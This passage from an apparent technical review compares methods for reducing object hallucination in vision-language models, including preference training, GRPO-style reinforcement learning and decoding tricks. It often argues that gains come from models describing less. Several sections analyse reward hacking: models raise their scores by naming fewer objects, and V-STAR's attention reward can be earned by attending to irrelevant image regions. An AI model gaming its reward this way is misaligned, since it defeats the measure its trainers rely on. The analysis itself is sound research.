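Computing the image margin on those pairs is also useful, even when the training doesn't include an image term. The image margin is β times the difference between the chosen answer's log-ratio with the right picture and its log-ratio with a similar wrong one. If the ordinary margin grows while the image margin stays near zero, the model is learning wording, and more training will probably make that worse.

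Other damage appears only in the model's own answers. After JoMPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell from 68.5 to 63.7, although its scores on several other general tests rose. Kim and Yoon suggest that the score fell because many ScienceQA questions depend more on knowledge than on the picture. Another common sign of damage is shorter descriptions that mention fewer real objects. A third pass through the data raised JoMPO's AMBER rate from 20.8% to 22.4% at the lowest β but made almost no difference at higher values, so the number of passes is a poor guide to when to stop training.

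### Why the reported gains cannot be ranked

Four of these papers report AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the share of descriptions with at least one invented object.

| Method | Before training (%) | Ordinary DPO (%) | New method (%) | Same pairs for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | 34.7 | 34.5 | 24.5 | Yes |
| JoMPO | 34.7 | 26.8 | 20.8 | Yes |
| P²-DPO | 36.4 | 34.5 | 26.7 | No |
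| C²-DPO | 35.5 | 14.9 | 13.8 | Yes |

C²-DPO has the lowest final rate, but ordinary DPO on the same pairs is only 1.1 points behind. Ordinary DPO's results range from 14.9% to 34.5%, so the pairs and the training setup matter at least as much as the new losses. The rates reported for HA-DPO on Object HalBench also differ between papers, as they do on AMBER. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Ko and colleagues list 37.0%, Wang and colleagues 39.9%, and Kim and Yoon 54.0%.

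Methods are even harder to compare when they are tested on different base models. P²-DPO lowered the AMBER rate by 9.7 points on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 4.1 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.9 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. If these results had been published as three different methods, one would have seemed ten times as good as another. As with ViPSy, the older model had more mistakes that were easy to remove, and the newer ones may already have had similar training.

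Reductions in hallucination are hard to compare even as percentages, because a model can lower its rate by describing less of the image. JoMPO lowered the AMBER hallucination rate by 40% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and 57% on Qwen2-VL-7B. But coverage rose by 7 points on LLaVA and fell by 10 on Qwen2-VL, so the larger reduction came partly from describing less.

Rankings can change with the base model, even when one team tests every method on the same data. Deng and colleagues used the edited pictures to compare six methods on two base models. IC-VCO came first on both. SymMPO was second on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave but second to last on LLaVA-OneVision, where less than a point separated all six methods. With such small gaps, a different random seed might change the order again. A team choosing a method should run it several times on its own model, alongside ordinary DPO on the same pairs.

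## Training on the model's own answers and reasoning

DPO usually learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, which becomes less useful as the model stops making the errors in it. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model writes new answers throughout training. The reward must be something a program can compute quickly, such as whether the final answer is correct or how many objects in a description are not in the image. With a poorly chosen reward, a model can score higher by describing less of the image, or improve at visual mathematics even when the training pictures contain nothing useful.

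### How GRPO scores a group of answers

Most recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems in text. Older methods trained an extra network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often five to eight, to one image and question.
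2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (the answer's reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

4. Training makes every word in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

A limit on each update stops one lucky answer from changing the model too much, and a drift penalty applies as in RLHF.

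Suppose the model describes the kitchen photograph four times, and the reward for each description is the share of mentioned objects that are in the photograph. The photograph has no forks or knives. The four rewards have an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

| Objects mentioned | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Table, chairs, vase, flowers, forks | 0.8 | 0 |
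| Table, chairs, vase, window, knives | 0.8 | 0 |
| Table, chairs, vase, forks, knives | 0.6 | −1.41 |

Training most strongly reinforces the description that mentions only a table. It does not reinforce the second and third, although each names four real objects. In the last description, it makes "chairs" and "vase" less likely along with "forks" and "knives", because the same advantage applies to the whole answer.

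Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences count as much as large ones. Rewards of 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 would give the same four advantages. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

### Descriptions that say less

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Saying Less* that this happens in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to describe images and measured the results with a combined score, which is like HalFscore but counts only objects. It uses 1 minus per-object CHAIR as precision and coverage as recall. The table gives this score on two sets of images, along with accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions. DAPO and Dr. GRPO are variants of GRPO.

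| Training | AMBER descriptions | MSCOCO descriptions | AMBER yes-or-no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 83.9 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.8 |
| mDPO | 76.3 | 74.2 | 82.9 |
| OPA-DPO | 67.8 | 72.2 | 85.4 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 83.8 |
| DAPO | 61.1 | 51.8 | 83.1 |
| Dr. GRPO | 68.3 | 65.1 | 84.1 |
| SCAPO (their own) | 82.8 | 79.6 | 87.4 |

All three GRPO-type methods made the descriptions worse by this measure. Before training, the model had a per-object hallucination rate of 4.9% on AMBER and a coverage of 64%. If GRPO left the hallucination rate anywhere between zero and 4.9%, its score of 69.9 implies that coverage fell to about 54% or 55%. The same calculation for DAPO gives 44% or 45%. In a separate count, the average number of facts in detailed descriptions also fell, from 41.6 before training to 31.7 after GRPO and 24.3 after DAPO.

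When Long and colleagues rewarded whole answers only for avoiding hallucination, the hallucination rate fell to 4% and coverage collapsed. When they added coverage to the reward, coverage rose, but the hallucination rate also rose, to 17%. A single score for a long answer does not identify which claims earned the reward.

### A reward for each part of a sentence

SCAPO, short for subsentence-level credit assignment for on-policy optimisation, gives each part of a sentence its own reward:

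- −1 if it mentions any listed object that is not in the image;
- +1 if it mentions at least one real object for the first time and invents none;
- 0 if it only repeats real objects;
- −0.1 if it mentions no listed object.

In the answer "Chairs surround the table, forks and knives lie on it, and the room looks inviting," the first part earns a reward of +1, the second −1 and the third −0.1. Training therefore makes the words about the chairs more likely, those about the cutlery less likely, and those about the room slightly less likely. SCAPO uses these rewards directly as advantages, without comparing them with the rewards of other answers.

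To score each part, the program needs a record of which objects are absent from the image as well as which are present. Long and colleagues therefore built DOPA, a set of 5,000 MSCOCO training images labelled for 160 types of object, chosen from those the model tended to mention. Another vision-language model, Qwen3.6-27B, labelled each type as present or absent in each image, producing 800,000 labels. The program only has to look these up during training.

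People checked 30 random images for each type of object, and the researchers revised the instructions until a new sample had no errors. This check could easily miss a tendency to overlook rare objects. Nearly half of the types appear in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images, so a sample of 30 would typically contain no image with the object. Even with an error rate of 5%, a sample of 30 would have no errors 21% of the time.

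The labels still matter. SCAPO raised AMBER coverage to 73% with DOPA's labels but only to 66% with MSCOCO's own. But GRPO also trained on DOPA and did badly, so dense labels are not enough without a reward for each part.

Almost all of SCAPO's improvement on AMBER came from higher coverage, since the hallucination rate fell only from 4.9% to 4.8%. On MMHal-Bench, the share of answers with a hallucination fell from 39.6% to 33.3%, a drop of six answers out of 96. The image encoder was frozen during training, so the extra coverage probably came from the model mentioning more of what its image vectors already contained.

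Most of the SCAPO model's advantage on yes-or-no questions came from writing a description of the image before answering and using it as extra context. The original model improved from 83.9% to 86.9% when it did the same, so training added only another half a point.

Long and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves. The GRPO-type methods used SCAPO's training settings where these applied, which may not have been the best settings for them. The DPO-type methods learned from pairs of the model's own answers that Qwen3.6-27B had labelled, and did not use the DOPA labels, so they differ from SCAPO in training data as well as method. SCAPO's gain was smaller on the newer Qwen3-VL, whose AMBER score rose from 76.0 to 78.8.

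Like CHAIR, the reward cannot detect wrong colours or check objects outside its list. Three new objects in one part get no more reward than one, so a model might learn to spread its objects over many short phrases.

### Learning from blank pictures

A model that reasons before answering may write hundreds of words, yet training usually rewards only a correct final answer in the right format. This suits mathematics, where a program can check the answer. But a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model read an angle from the diagram or guessed it.

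In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the images contribute to this kind of training. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL with GRPO on Geometry3K, which has 2,100 training problems with diagrams. In some versions, they replaced every diagram with a blank image or a random one from the dataset. In another, they kept the diagrams but removed the conditions and the question from the text. After training, they tested every model with the correct images on four sets of mathematics problems.

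| Training | 3B model, average (%) | 7B model, average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| Correct images | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| Blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| Random images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| Correct images, text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

For the smaller model, blank images gave half the gain that correct images did. For the larger model, blank images gave 86% of the gain, and random images did 0.7 points better than correct ones. That difference is too small to show that random images are better, but the correct images evidently added little.

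The model can learn from blank images because it sometimes gets the right answer without seeing the diagram. The 7-billion-parameter model initially solved 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems this way. If one of five attempts is right, that attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 2, and the others get −0.5. Training then reinforces every step of the successful attempt, including any angle the model made up. It also reinforces useful habits, such as setting up the right equation, that carry over to problems with real diagrams. Some of the gain may come from simpler changes, such as learning to give the answer in the expected format.

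The trained models still use images. When Zhang and colleagues blanked the test images, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 22 to 23 points, whether it had no extra training, ordinary training or training on blank images. So the training left the model's use of images about the same and mostly improved something else. Results on MathVerse, which presents problems with varying amounts of text, support this. Ordinary GRPO raised accuracy by 5.0 points on the versions with the most text, but by only 0.8 and 1.7 points on the two that relied most on the diagram.

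### When the same reward does teach a model to look

The training questions seem to determine what the model learns. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, found that models trained without visual information recovered roughly half of the usual gain at 3 billion parameters and nearly four fifths at 7 billion. But on a task where the model had to find a target in a crowded scene, training with real images raised accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5%, on scenes more crowded than any in the training set. Training with plain grey images produced almost none of this gain in any of four runs.

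The reward was again for a correct answer in the right format, but finding a target requires looking at the image, whereas a model can often improve at geometry without looking at the diagram. When Ye and colleagues kept the real images but added a caption that answered the training question, the model could earn the reward by reading the caption, and the gain fell by nearly two thirds.

A team can therefore check its training by repeating the run with blank images. If the blank version improves nearly as much, the training is not teaching the model to use its images. Choosing questions that need the image, as FaithTwI did for zooming, may then help more than collecting more questions of the same kind.

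### Does longer reasoning weaken the link to the image?

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse overall on five tests of perception and hallucination. They also gave less attention to the image, and even less as their reasoning got longer.

To test the effect of reasoning length, the researchers took the average difference between a model's internal vectors during long and short reasoning. Adding this difference to the vectors made the reasoning longer, and subtracting it made the reasoning shorter. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy typically rose and then fell. Mathematics problems benefited from longer reasoning, while perception questions did best with short or moderate reasoning. Removing all the content of the reasoning also lowered accuracy.

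The training method may matter as much as the length. On 500 perception questions, four 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning alone got 60% to 63% right. Two that had first learned from written examples of reasoning got 56% and 59%. The models also differed in their training data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Later results suggest that whether reasoning training increases hallucination depends on the model and the test. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On MMHal-Bench, three scored lower than the original and three scored higher, with VL-Rethinker reaching 4.06 against the original's 3.50. All six did better than the original on POPE's questions about randomly chosen absent objects.

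Falling attention to the image is also hard to interpret. *Look on Demand* (2026) points out that the number of image vectors stays fixed while the text grows, so the image's share of attention shrinks automatically. If a model gave equal attention to each of 1,000 image vectors and 100 words, the image would get 91% of the total. After another 900 words of reasoning, it would get 50%, even if the model still weighted them all equally. A lower share can also be reasonable if the model has already written down what it needs from the picture.

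Where the attention goes may be more informative. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) reports that models' attention moves to irrelevant parts of the image when they reason, and that they attend more to the relevant parts when they answer correctly. The second finding is still only a correlation, so the added attention may not be what makes the answers correct.

Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, looked for a cause of hallucination specific to reasoning. They divided the reasoning steps of one model, R1-Onevision-7B, into those that stayed with the picture and those that made associations, such as imagining what might happen next. The associative steps had about five times the hallucination rate. The categories themselves probably explain some of this difference, because a step that goes beyond the picture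 has more room to be wrong. But when the researchers made the model less likely to choose words that its image vectors did not clearly support, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell by 30%.

Errors in the reasoning tend to reappear in the answer. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing Through the Chain* that the answer almost never contained invented objects when the reasoning contained none. This may be partly because easy pictures make errors unlikely in both. Still, the answer comes after the reasoning and often summarises it, so correcting the reasoning is a sensible way to improve the answer.

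### Preferences about the reasoning

DPO on whole responses does this poorly. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) applied OPA-DPO to reasoning models and found that the preference grew faster for the final answer than for the reasoning. Training on pairs that shared the same reasoning and differed only in the answer worked about as well, so comparing different reasoning had apparently contributed little.

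Their method, reasoning-conditioned DPO (RC-DPO), adds a second loss that keeps the good answer fixed and changes the reasoning before it:

loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of the answer after good reasoning − β × log-ratio of the same answer after damaged reasoning).

The model explores many possible continuations step by step to find good reasoning, and another model scores them for accuracy and logic. A program makes damaged reasoning by deleting the 20% of words that attended most to the image. For example, "There is a vase of flowers on the table" might become "There is a of on the table". If the answer about the vase has a log-ratio of +2 after the intact version and −1 after the damaged one, the margin is 0.3 at β = 0.1 and the loss is 0.55.

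The table gives the share of Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object.

| Model | Before (%) | OPA-DPO (%) | RC-DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 36.7 | 40.0 | 21.7 |
| MM-Eureka | 34.0 | 29.0 | 21.3 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 30.7 | 30.3 | 18.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 31.7 | 27.0 | 24.3 |

RC-DPO did best on all four models, though this test does not measure coverage. Why it works is less certain. Damaged reasoning is often ungrammatical, so a model could lower the loss by giving less weight to broken sentences. That would not help it resist a fluent false statement such as "There are forks on the table". Kong and colleagues suggest adding subtler errors.

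The new loss also makes the answer depend more on the reasoning, which helps only if the reasoning is right. RC-DPO therefore relies on ordinary DPO, which it keeps as its main loss, to make good reasoning more likely. Deng and colleagues object to image terms because an unknown offset does not cancel, and the same objection applies here.

### Training the early steps separately

In grounded context preference optimisation (Groc-PO), Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Groc-PO*, divide the task into three stages and collect preference pairs for each. For the kitchen photograph they might be:

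1. List the objects and their main attributes.
2. Describe the scene.
3. Answer a harder question, such as whether the table is ready for a meal.

If the model lists forks and knives in the first stage, it will probably get the last question wrong. Groc-PO therefore trains on each stage separately, with the preferred answers from earlier stages in the prompt. The second-stage pairs come from RLHF-V. GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers for the other two stages, and people checked about 12% of the preferred answers. The full set has 17,199 pairs for 5,733 images.

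The loss gives more weight to pairs that the model cannot yet tell apart. It also gives more weight to later stages (1, 1.25 and 1.5), which is a strange choice for a method meant to correct early mistakes.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Groc-PO raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.01 to 2.76 and lowered the share of answers with a hallucination from 61% to 47%. The researchers' DPO baseline reached 2.14 and 58%. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 36.4% to 25.2%, slightly worse than the 24.5% they list for mDPO. The paper does not give AMBER coverage. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate fell from 40% to 32%.

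It is unclear how much the stages contributed. Zheng and colleagues trained a version on the same pairs without the earlier answers in the prompt, and it scored only 2.17, which they take as evidence that the context matters. But they call this version "Flattened DPO", which suggests that it also used the ordinary loss. With the ordinary loss and the full context, the score was 2.24, so the context may have added only 0.07. Most of the improvement would then come from the stage weights. The result needs repeating on other data because it is sensitive to these weights. Raising the last stage's weight from 1.5 to 2 cut the score from 2.76 to 2.40.

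Accurate early steps do not guarantee a correct answer. *Beyond Where to Look* (2026) reports that training on perception improves grounding but can leave errors in the reasoning that follows. Box rewards for objects mentioned in the reasoning can leave the same kind of errors.

### Rewarding attention to the image

Qian and colleagues' V-STAR method extends GRPO with a reward for attention. The researchers found that hallucinations often began just after words such as "however" and "therefore", where the model's next-word predictions were uncertain and it attended less to the image. Accurate and hallucinated words differed most clearly in the network's middle layers.

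V-STAR measures uncertainty at each word by how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. Where uncertainty is high, a program scores how strongly layers 11 to 20 attend to the image, giving 0.4 for high attention, 0.2 for moderate attention and 0 for low attention. It averages these scores over all the uncertain points and adds the average to the reward for a correct answer, along with a small bonus for attention throughout the response.

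V-STAR also trains the model to check itself. After some first attempts, the system inserts an instruction to reflect, and the model continues from there. The system then deletes the instruction from the training text so that the model learns to reflect without being told. The model earns a reward for saying "Wait" only if its attention to the image is high enough afterwards. This condition matters because reflection often changes nothing. An untrained model prompted to reflect corrected its mistake in only 8 of 72 cases. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) likewise found that models reflected more when essential visual information was missing but still had limited ability to decline to answer.

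The table shows what each part added to Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | Geometry3K (%) | RealWorldQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 59.2 | 68.8 |
| Reward for the answer only | 3.81 | 62.4 | 69.7 |
| Attention reward, no reflection | 3.92 | 67.3 | 71.7 |
| Reflection, no attention reward | 3.99 | 67.0 | 71.6 |
| Both | 4.12 | 68.9 | 72.6 |

Rewarding correct answers alone gave half of the improvement on MMHal-Bench. The attention reward alone added only 0.11 there but helped more on geometry. Either reward alone gave most of the remaining gain on Geometry3K and RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes.

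The attention reward is open to reward hacking. It sums attention over the whole image, so a model can earn it by attending to an empty wall. In Qian and colleagues' examples, attention concentrates on relevant objects after training, but the reward does not require this. Swapping or masking the relevant object would better test whether the extra attention affects the answer.

On MMVP, which tests visual details that image encoders often miss, V-STAR scored 47.1%, against 47.3% before training.

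## Checking whether the trained model sees better or says less

A model's hallucination rate can fall because the model recognises more of the image, or just because it mentions fewer objects. Invented objects tend to come late in a description, so stopping early removes a larger share of them than of real objects.

In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) used this to train a model to stop sooner. In ordinary instruction tuning, every word of a reference answer also teaches the model not to stop at that point. If the reference contains more detail than the model can make out, the model learns to keep writing anyway. They removed this training signal and briefly trained LLaVA-1.5-7B further. Its captions shrank from 101 to 76 words, and the share with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 36.8%. Coverage fell from 77.1% to 74.3%. Many users would accept slightly lower coverage for fewer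 invented objects, but the method does not improve what the model sees.

Reinforcement learning with a single reward for the whole answer can teach a model the same shortcut. Training on preference pairs can too, even when the trained model's captions stay long.

### Four trained models that name fewer objects

In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) tested four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B: RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO, HA-DPO and CSR. CSR learned from the model's ratings of its own answers, corrected with CLIP scores. Each model described 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail. Object F1 combines coverage with the share of named object types that are in the image.

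| Model | Per-object CHAIR (%) | Coverage (%) | Object F1 | Words per caption | Object types per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | 14.4 | 80.5 | 76.9 | 89.7 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 76.5 | 77.6 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 83.5 | 2.8 |

All four models hallucinated less and covered less, and none had a statistically significant gain in F1. RLAIF-V came closest, with a gain of 1.8 points, but on a second set of 500 photographs it gained only 0.5. CSR had a statistically significant loss of 2.0 points on the second set.

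F1 weights omissions and inventions roughly equally. Someone who minds inventions much more would still choose RLAIF-V, since only 7% of the object types it names are wrong, compared with 26% for the original model. The four models are also not a random sample of preference-trained models. Lee left out POVID because it did not lower coverage, though it hardly lowered hallucination either.

### Comparing the models at equal coverage

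A fairer comparison makes the original model say less too, and then asks how much of the trained model's advantage is left:

1. At each step, the model scores a marker that ends the answer along with all the ordinary words. Add a constant to the marker's score, so that the model stops sooner.
2. Raise the constant until the original model's coverage matches the trained model's. To avoid fitting the noise in particular photographs, choose the constant on half of them and compare the models on the other half.
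3. Subtract the trained model's hallucination rate from that of the shortened original. This is the gain that remains at equal coverage.
4. Compute the stopping share, the part of the gain that stopping early reproduces:

stopping share = 1 − gain remaining at equal coverage / total gain.

This takes little computing. If the model always picks the highest-scoring word, the constant changes where a caption ends but not the words before it. We can therefore get the result for every value of the constant by cutting one set of captions from the original model at different places.

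RLAIF-V lowered per-object CHAIR from 14.39% to 3.39%, a drop of 10.99 points when calculated from the unrounded rates. When the original model stopped early enough to match RLAIF-V's coverage of 68.4%, its rate was 7.64%, still 4.25 points above RLAIF-V's. Stopping early therefore accounts for 1 − 4.25/10.99, or 61%, of the drop, with a wide margin of error from 48% to 74%.

| Model | Total gain (points) | Gain at equal coverage (points) | Stopping share (%) | Stopping share, second set (%) | Stopping share on AMBER (%) |
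|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 10.99 | 4.25 | 61 | 58 | 20 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 10.49 | 2.39 | 77 | 61 | 64 |
| CSR | 8.90 | 1.28 | 86 | 74 | 103 |

Across the two sets of MSCOCO photographs, stopping the untrained model early reproduced 58% to 86% of the gain. The 103% for CSR means stopping early did slightly better than training. HA-DPO's total gain was only 2.32 points, too small to calculate a meaningful share from, and the study found no clear sign that any of it remained at equal coverage.

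The comparison also changes how the methods rank. RLAIF-V and CHAIR-DPO had almost the same total gain, but RLAIF-V kept significantly more of it at equal coverage.

Prompting for brevity is a better way to shorten descriptions than stopping them early. When Lee asked the original model to describe the image "briefly", per-object CHAIR fell to 11.5%, while coverage fell only 1.5 points, to 79.0%. Changing one word in the prompt thus achieved about 27% of RLAIF-V's gain.

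The trained models kept writing but named fewer things, mostly leaving out objects that the original model mentioned late. Of the real objects in the first third of the original model's list for each photograph, RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR left out 3% to 7%. In the last third, they left out 36% to 51%. Because the trained models did not stop especially early, a stopping share of 61% does not mean that 61% of the gain came from stopping.

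### Why caption length is a poor check

Researchers often compare caption lengths to check whether a model hallucinates less only because it says less. *Tell Models Where to Deviate* (2026), for example, reports that its method shortened AMBER captions only slightly, from 75.6 words to 74.5, as evidence that the lower hallucination rate did not come from much shorter captions. RLAIF-V would pass this check because its captions were four words longer than the original model's, but they named a third fewer types of object.

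When Lee matched the models by length instead of coverage, stopping early reproduced 0% of RLAIF-V's gain, 14% of CHAIR-DPO's and 22% of CSR's. The trained models' captions were nearly as long as the original model's, so matching their length required little cutting. Matching coverage requires much more. At CHAIR-DPO's level of coverage, the original model's captions averaged 48 words, compared with 78 for CHAIR-DPO's.

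The extra words often repeat earlier content, and more than half of all object mentions in these captions were of a type of object already named. Repetition can lower per-object CHAIR, which counts every mention. The earlier kitchen caption named a woman, a sink, an oven, a cup and an invented microwave. If it mentioned the four real objects again, and then the sink once more, one of its ten mentions would be invented. Its score would improve from 20% to 10%, although one in five of the objects it names would still be invented. Counting each type of object once per caption avoids this.

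### Making the trained models write more

If the trained models lost coverage only because they stopped too soon, making them continue should restore it. Lee tested this by lowering the score of the end marker by up to 10, a very strong push to keep writing. RLAIF-V recovered 2% of its lost coverage, CHAIR-DPO 9% and CSR 4%. On AMBER, they recovered 17%, 24% and 8%. These figures cover only reductions up to the point where 5% of captions reached the length limit.

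CHAIR-DPO's captions grew from 78 to 117 words, but the average number of object types rose only from 2.06 to 2.13. For all three models, 94% to 96% of the added mentions repeated something already in the caption. For one wedding photograph, RLAIF-V added a closing sentence about the couple enjoying their cake, though its caption had already mentioned the people and the cake.

The original model's captions named almost half of the real objects that each of the three trained models left out when describing the same photographs. The trained models' caution may still have been justified, because most of the guesses that training removed were wrong. On the second set of photographs, only 39% to 42% of the objects that the original model named and the trained model did not were real, compared with 73% of all the objects the original named.

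Lee then tried to restore the correct objects that the trained models had dropped. For each object that only the original model named, a program checked the original's confidence in that word and, if it was high enough, added "There is also a" and the object's name to the trained model's caption. This raised coverage on the second set to between 79.2% and 79.7%, just below the original's 80.1%, but more than half of the added objects were wrong. The share of named object types that were not in the image rose from 8% to 22% for RLAIF-V and from 8% to 25% for CHAIR-DPO, compared with 27% for the original.

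Only RLAIF-V kept a clear advantage, of 3.1 points, over the original model stopped at the same coverage. So CHAIR-DPO and CSR lost nearly all of their gain at full coverage, even with help from the original model.

### What the training did add

Preference training did more than make the models say less. At equal coverage, RLAIF-V kept 4.3 to 5.0 points of its gain across the two sets of photographs, CHAIR-DPO kept 2.4 to 4.6, and CSR kept 1.3 to 2.5. On AMBER, RLAIF-V lost only 1.8 points of coverage and kept 80% of its gain.

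A test with swapped images helps show where the remaining gain comes from. Lee took the original model's captions, which contained 3,177 mentions of real objects and 534 of invented ones, and computed how much training had changed the probability of each object word. RLAIF-V had made words for real objects about 15 times less likely on average, and words for invented objects about 1,000 times less likely. The reduction was therefore nearly 70 times as large for invented objects as for real ones. When the prompt contained a photograph from another example, it was only 2.3 times as large. Most of RLAIF-V's preference for real objects depended on having the right image.

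CHAIR-DPO showed no such dependence. It reduced the probability of invented objects 1.7 times as much as that of real ones, whether it was given the right photograph or the wrong one. It may have learned which objects LLaVA tends to invent in general, which would lower its hallucination rate at equal coverage without making it use the image more closely. CSR and HA-DPO showed no positive dependence either. However, the test scores the trained models on another model's sentences, and they might use the image more when they write their own.

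Lee also describes a similar study by Bu and Gao, *What Does Anti-Hallucination Training Buy?* (2026). They cut the original model's captions to match the coverage of preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then measured how many of the remaining removals of invented objects a small, fixed probe could reproduce, beyond what random deletion at the same positions would achieve. On MSCOCO, the probe accounted for the smallest share of the removals in RLAIF-V. In both studies, then, RLAIF-V's gain was the hardest to reproduce by simple methods.

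The results are less favourable on yes-or-no questions. On POPE's questions about randomly chosen absent objects, RLAIF-V's accuracy fell from 88.4% before training to 82.8% after, and its yes ratio fell from 40.6% to 33.5%. Lee shifted the original model's threshold for saying yes until its yes ratio matched each trained model's. This reproduced the accuracy of all four trained models to within 0.8 points on every set of POPE questions. Training had changed how readily the models said yes but had barely changed their ability to tell present objects from absent ones.

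These results cover one base model from 2023, one prompt and one way of picking words, and they don't cover colours, counts or positions. Other training has done better on coverage. Ordinary DPO on Kim and Yoon's pairs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER coverage by seven points while reducing hallucination. On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DPO slightly raised Long and colleagues' combined score for coverage and hallucination. Preference training therefore commonly reduces coverage, but the loss is avoidable. Nobody has yet published the equal-coverage comparison for enough models to show how common the loss is.

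### The same trade-off without training

Some methods reduce hallucination while the model is answering and leave its weights alone. The best known is visual contrastive decoding (VCD), which runs the model on the real image and on a noisy copy, then computes

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the real image − α × score with the noisy image.

Suppose "forks" and "vase" both score 5 with the real kitchen photograph, but with the noisy copy "forks" still scores 5 and "vase" only 2. With α = 1, "vase" rises to 8, while "forks" stays at 5 because the model scores it just as highly without a clear view.

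In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tested VCD and five other methods on three models with 7 billion parameters each. Like VCD, M3ID contrasts two sets of word scores. AGLA combines scores from the whole image with scores from a partly masked copy, and CAAC adjusts the model's attention to the image. CEI and AFTER change the model's internal vectors. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5.

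| Method | Per-object CHAIR (%) | Coverage (%) | AMBER descriptions with an invented object (%) | AMBER coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 79.6 | 31.3 | 48.7 |
| VCD | 16.0 | 80.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 |
| M3ID | 15.7 | 82.2 | 43.5 | 56.9 |
| AGLA | 14.7 | 78.2 | 36.7 | 51.0 |
| CAAC | 12.1 | 74.4 | 23.0 | 48.3 |
| CEI | 9.5 | 68.6 | 25.7 | 47.3 |
| AFTER | 10.5 | 76.5 | 30.3 | 51.4 |

Across the three models, the six methods gave 18 results on MSCOCO. The share of captions with an invented object fell in ten of them, and coverage also fell in nine of those ten. VCD and M3ID raised that share on all three models. The researchers had developed CAAC and CEI in earlier work, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

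Fazli and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal coverage, but Lee's figures allow a rough check. Both studies used LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same prompt and length limit, though on different MSCOCO photographs. When Lee ended the original model's captions early, at 76.4% coverage, their per-object CHAIR was 10.6%, practically the same as AFTER's. At 68.4% coverage it was 7.6%, better than CEI's 9.5% at similar coverage. CAAC had a higher hallucination rate and lower coverage than the original model stopped at 76.4%. On these photographs, none of the three methods seems to have done better than ending the caption early.

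The AMBER results are less one-sided. CAAC cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned an invented object by a quarter and lost only 0.4 points of coverage. AFTER improved both figures slightly, but it includes a small network trained on AMBER data, which may inflate its scores. The comparison may be unfair to AGLA because its code by default picks words at random according to their probabilities, while the unmodified model always took the most probable word. The researchers also kept each method's default settings, even on models for which its developers had not tuned it.

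Other tests show similar losses. In an example from *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), the method removed an invented oven from the caption of a kitchen photograph and kept the real refrigerator and sink, but made the caption shorter and less fluent. When Long and colleagues applied VTI, which shifts a model's internal vectors, to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 83.9% to 85.9%, but its combined score for descriptions fell from 76.5 to 47.7. For any plausible hallucination rate, that score implies that coverage fell from 64% to about a third.

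Fazli and colleagues also checked general ability with MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions chosen because they need the image. No method helped consistently, and several lowered the scores. But the unmodified models got only 32% to 34% right, and guessing would get 25%. A loss of ability could lower such scores only a little, and with 250 questions per subject, chance can move a subject's score by five or six points. The same problem weakens Lee's finding that preference training made no significant difference on MMStar, since LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 32.9% before training.

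### What to report

A team that claims to have reduced hallucination should report these results for the model before and after the change, on the same images and with the same prompt:

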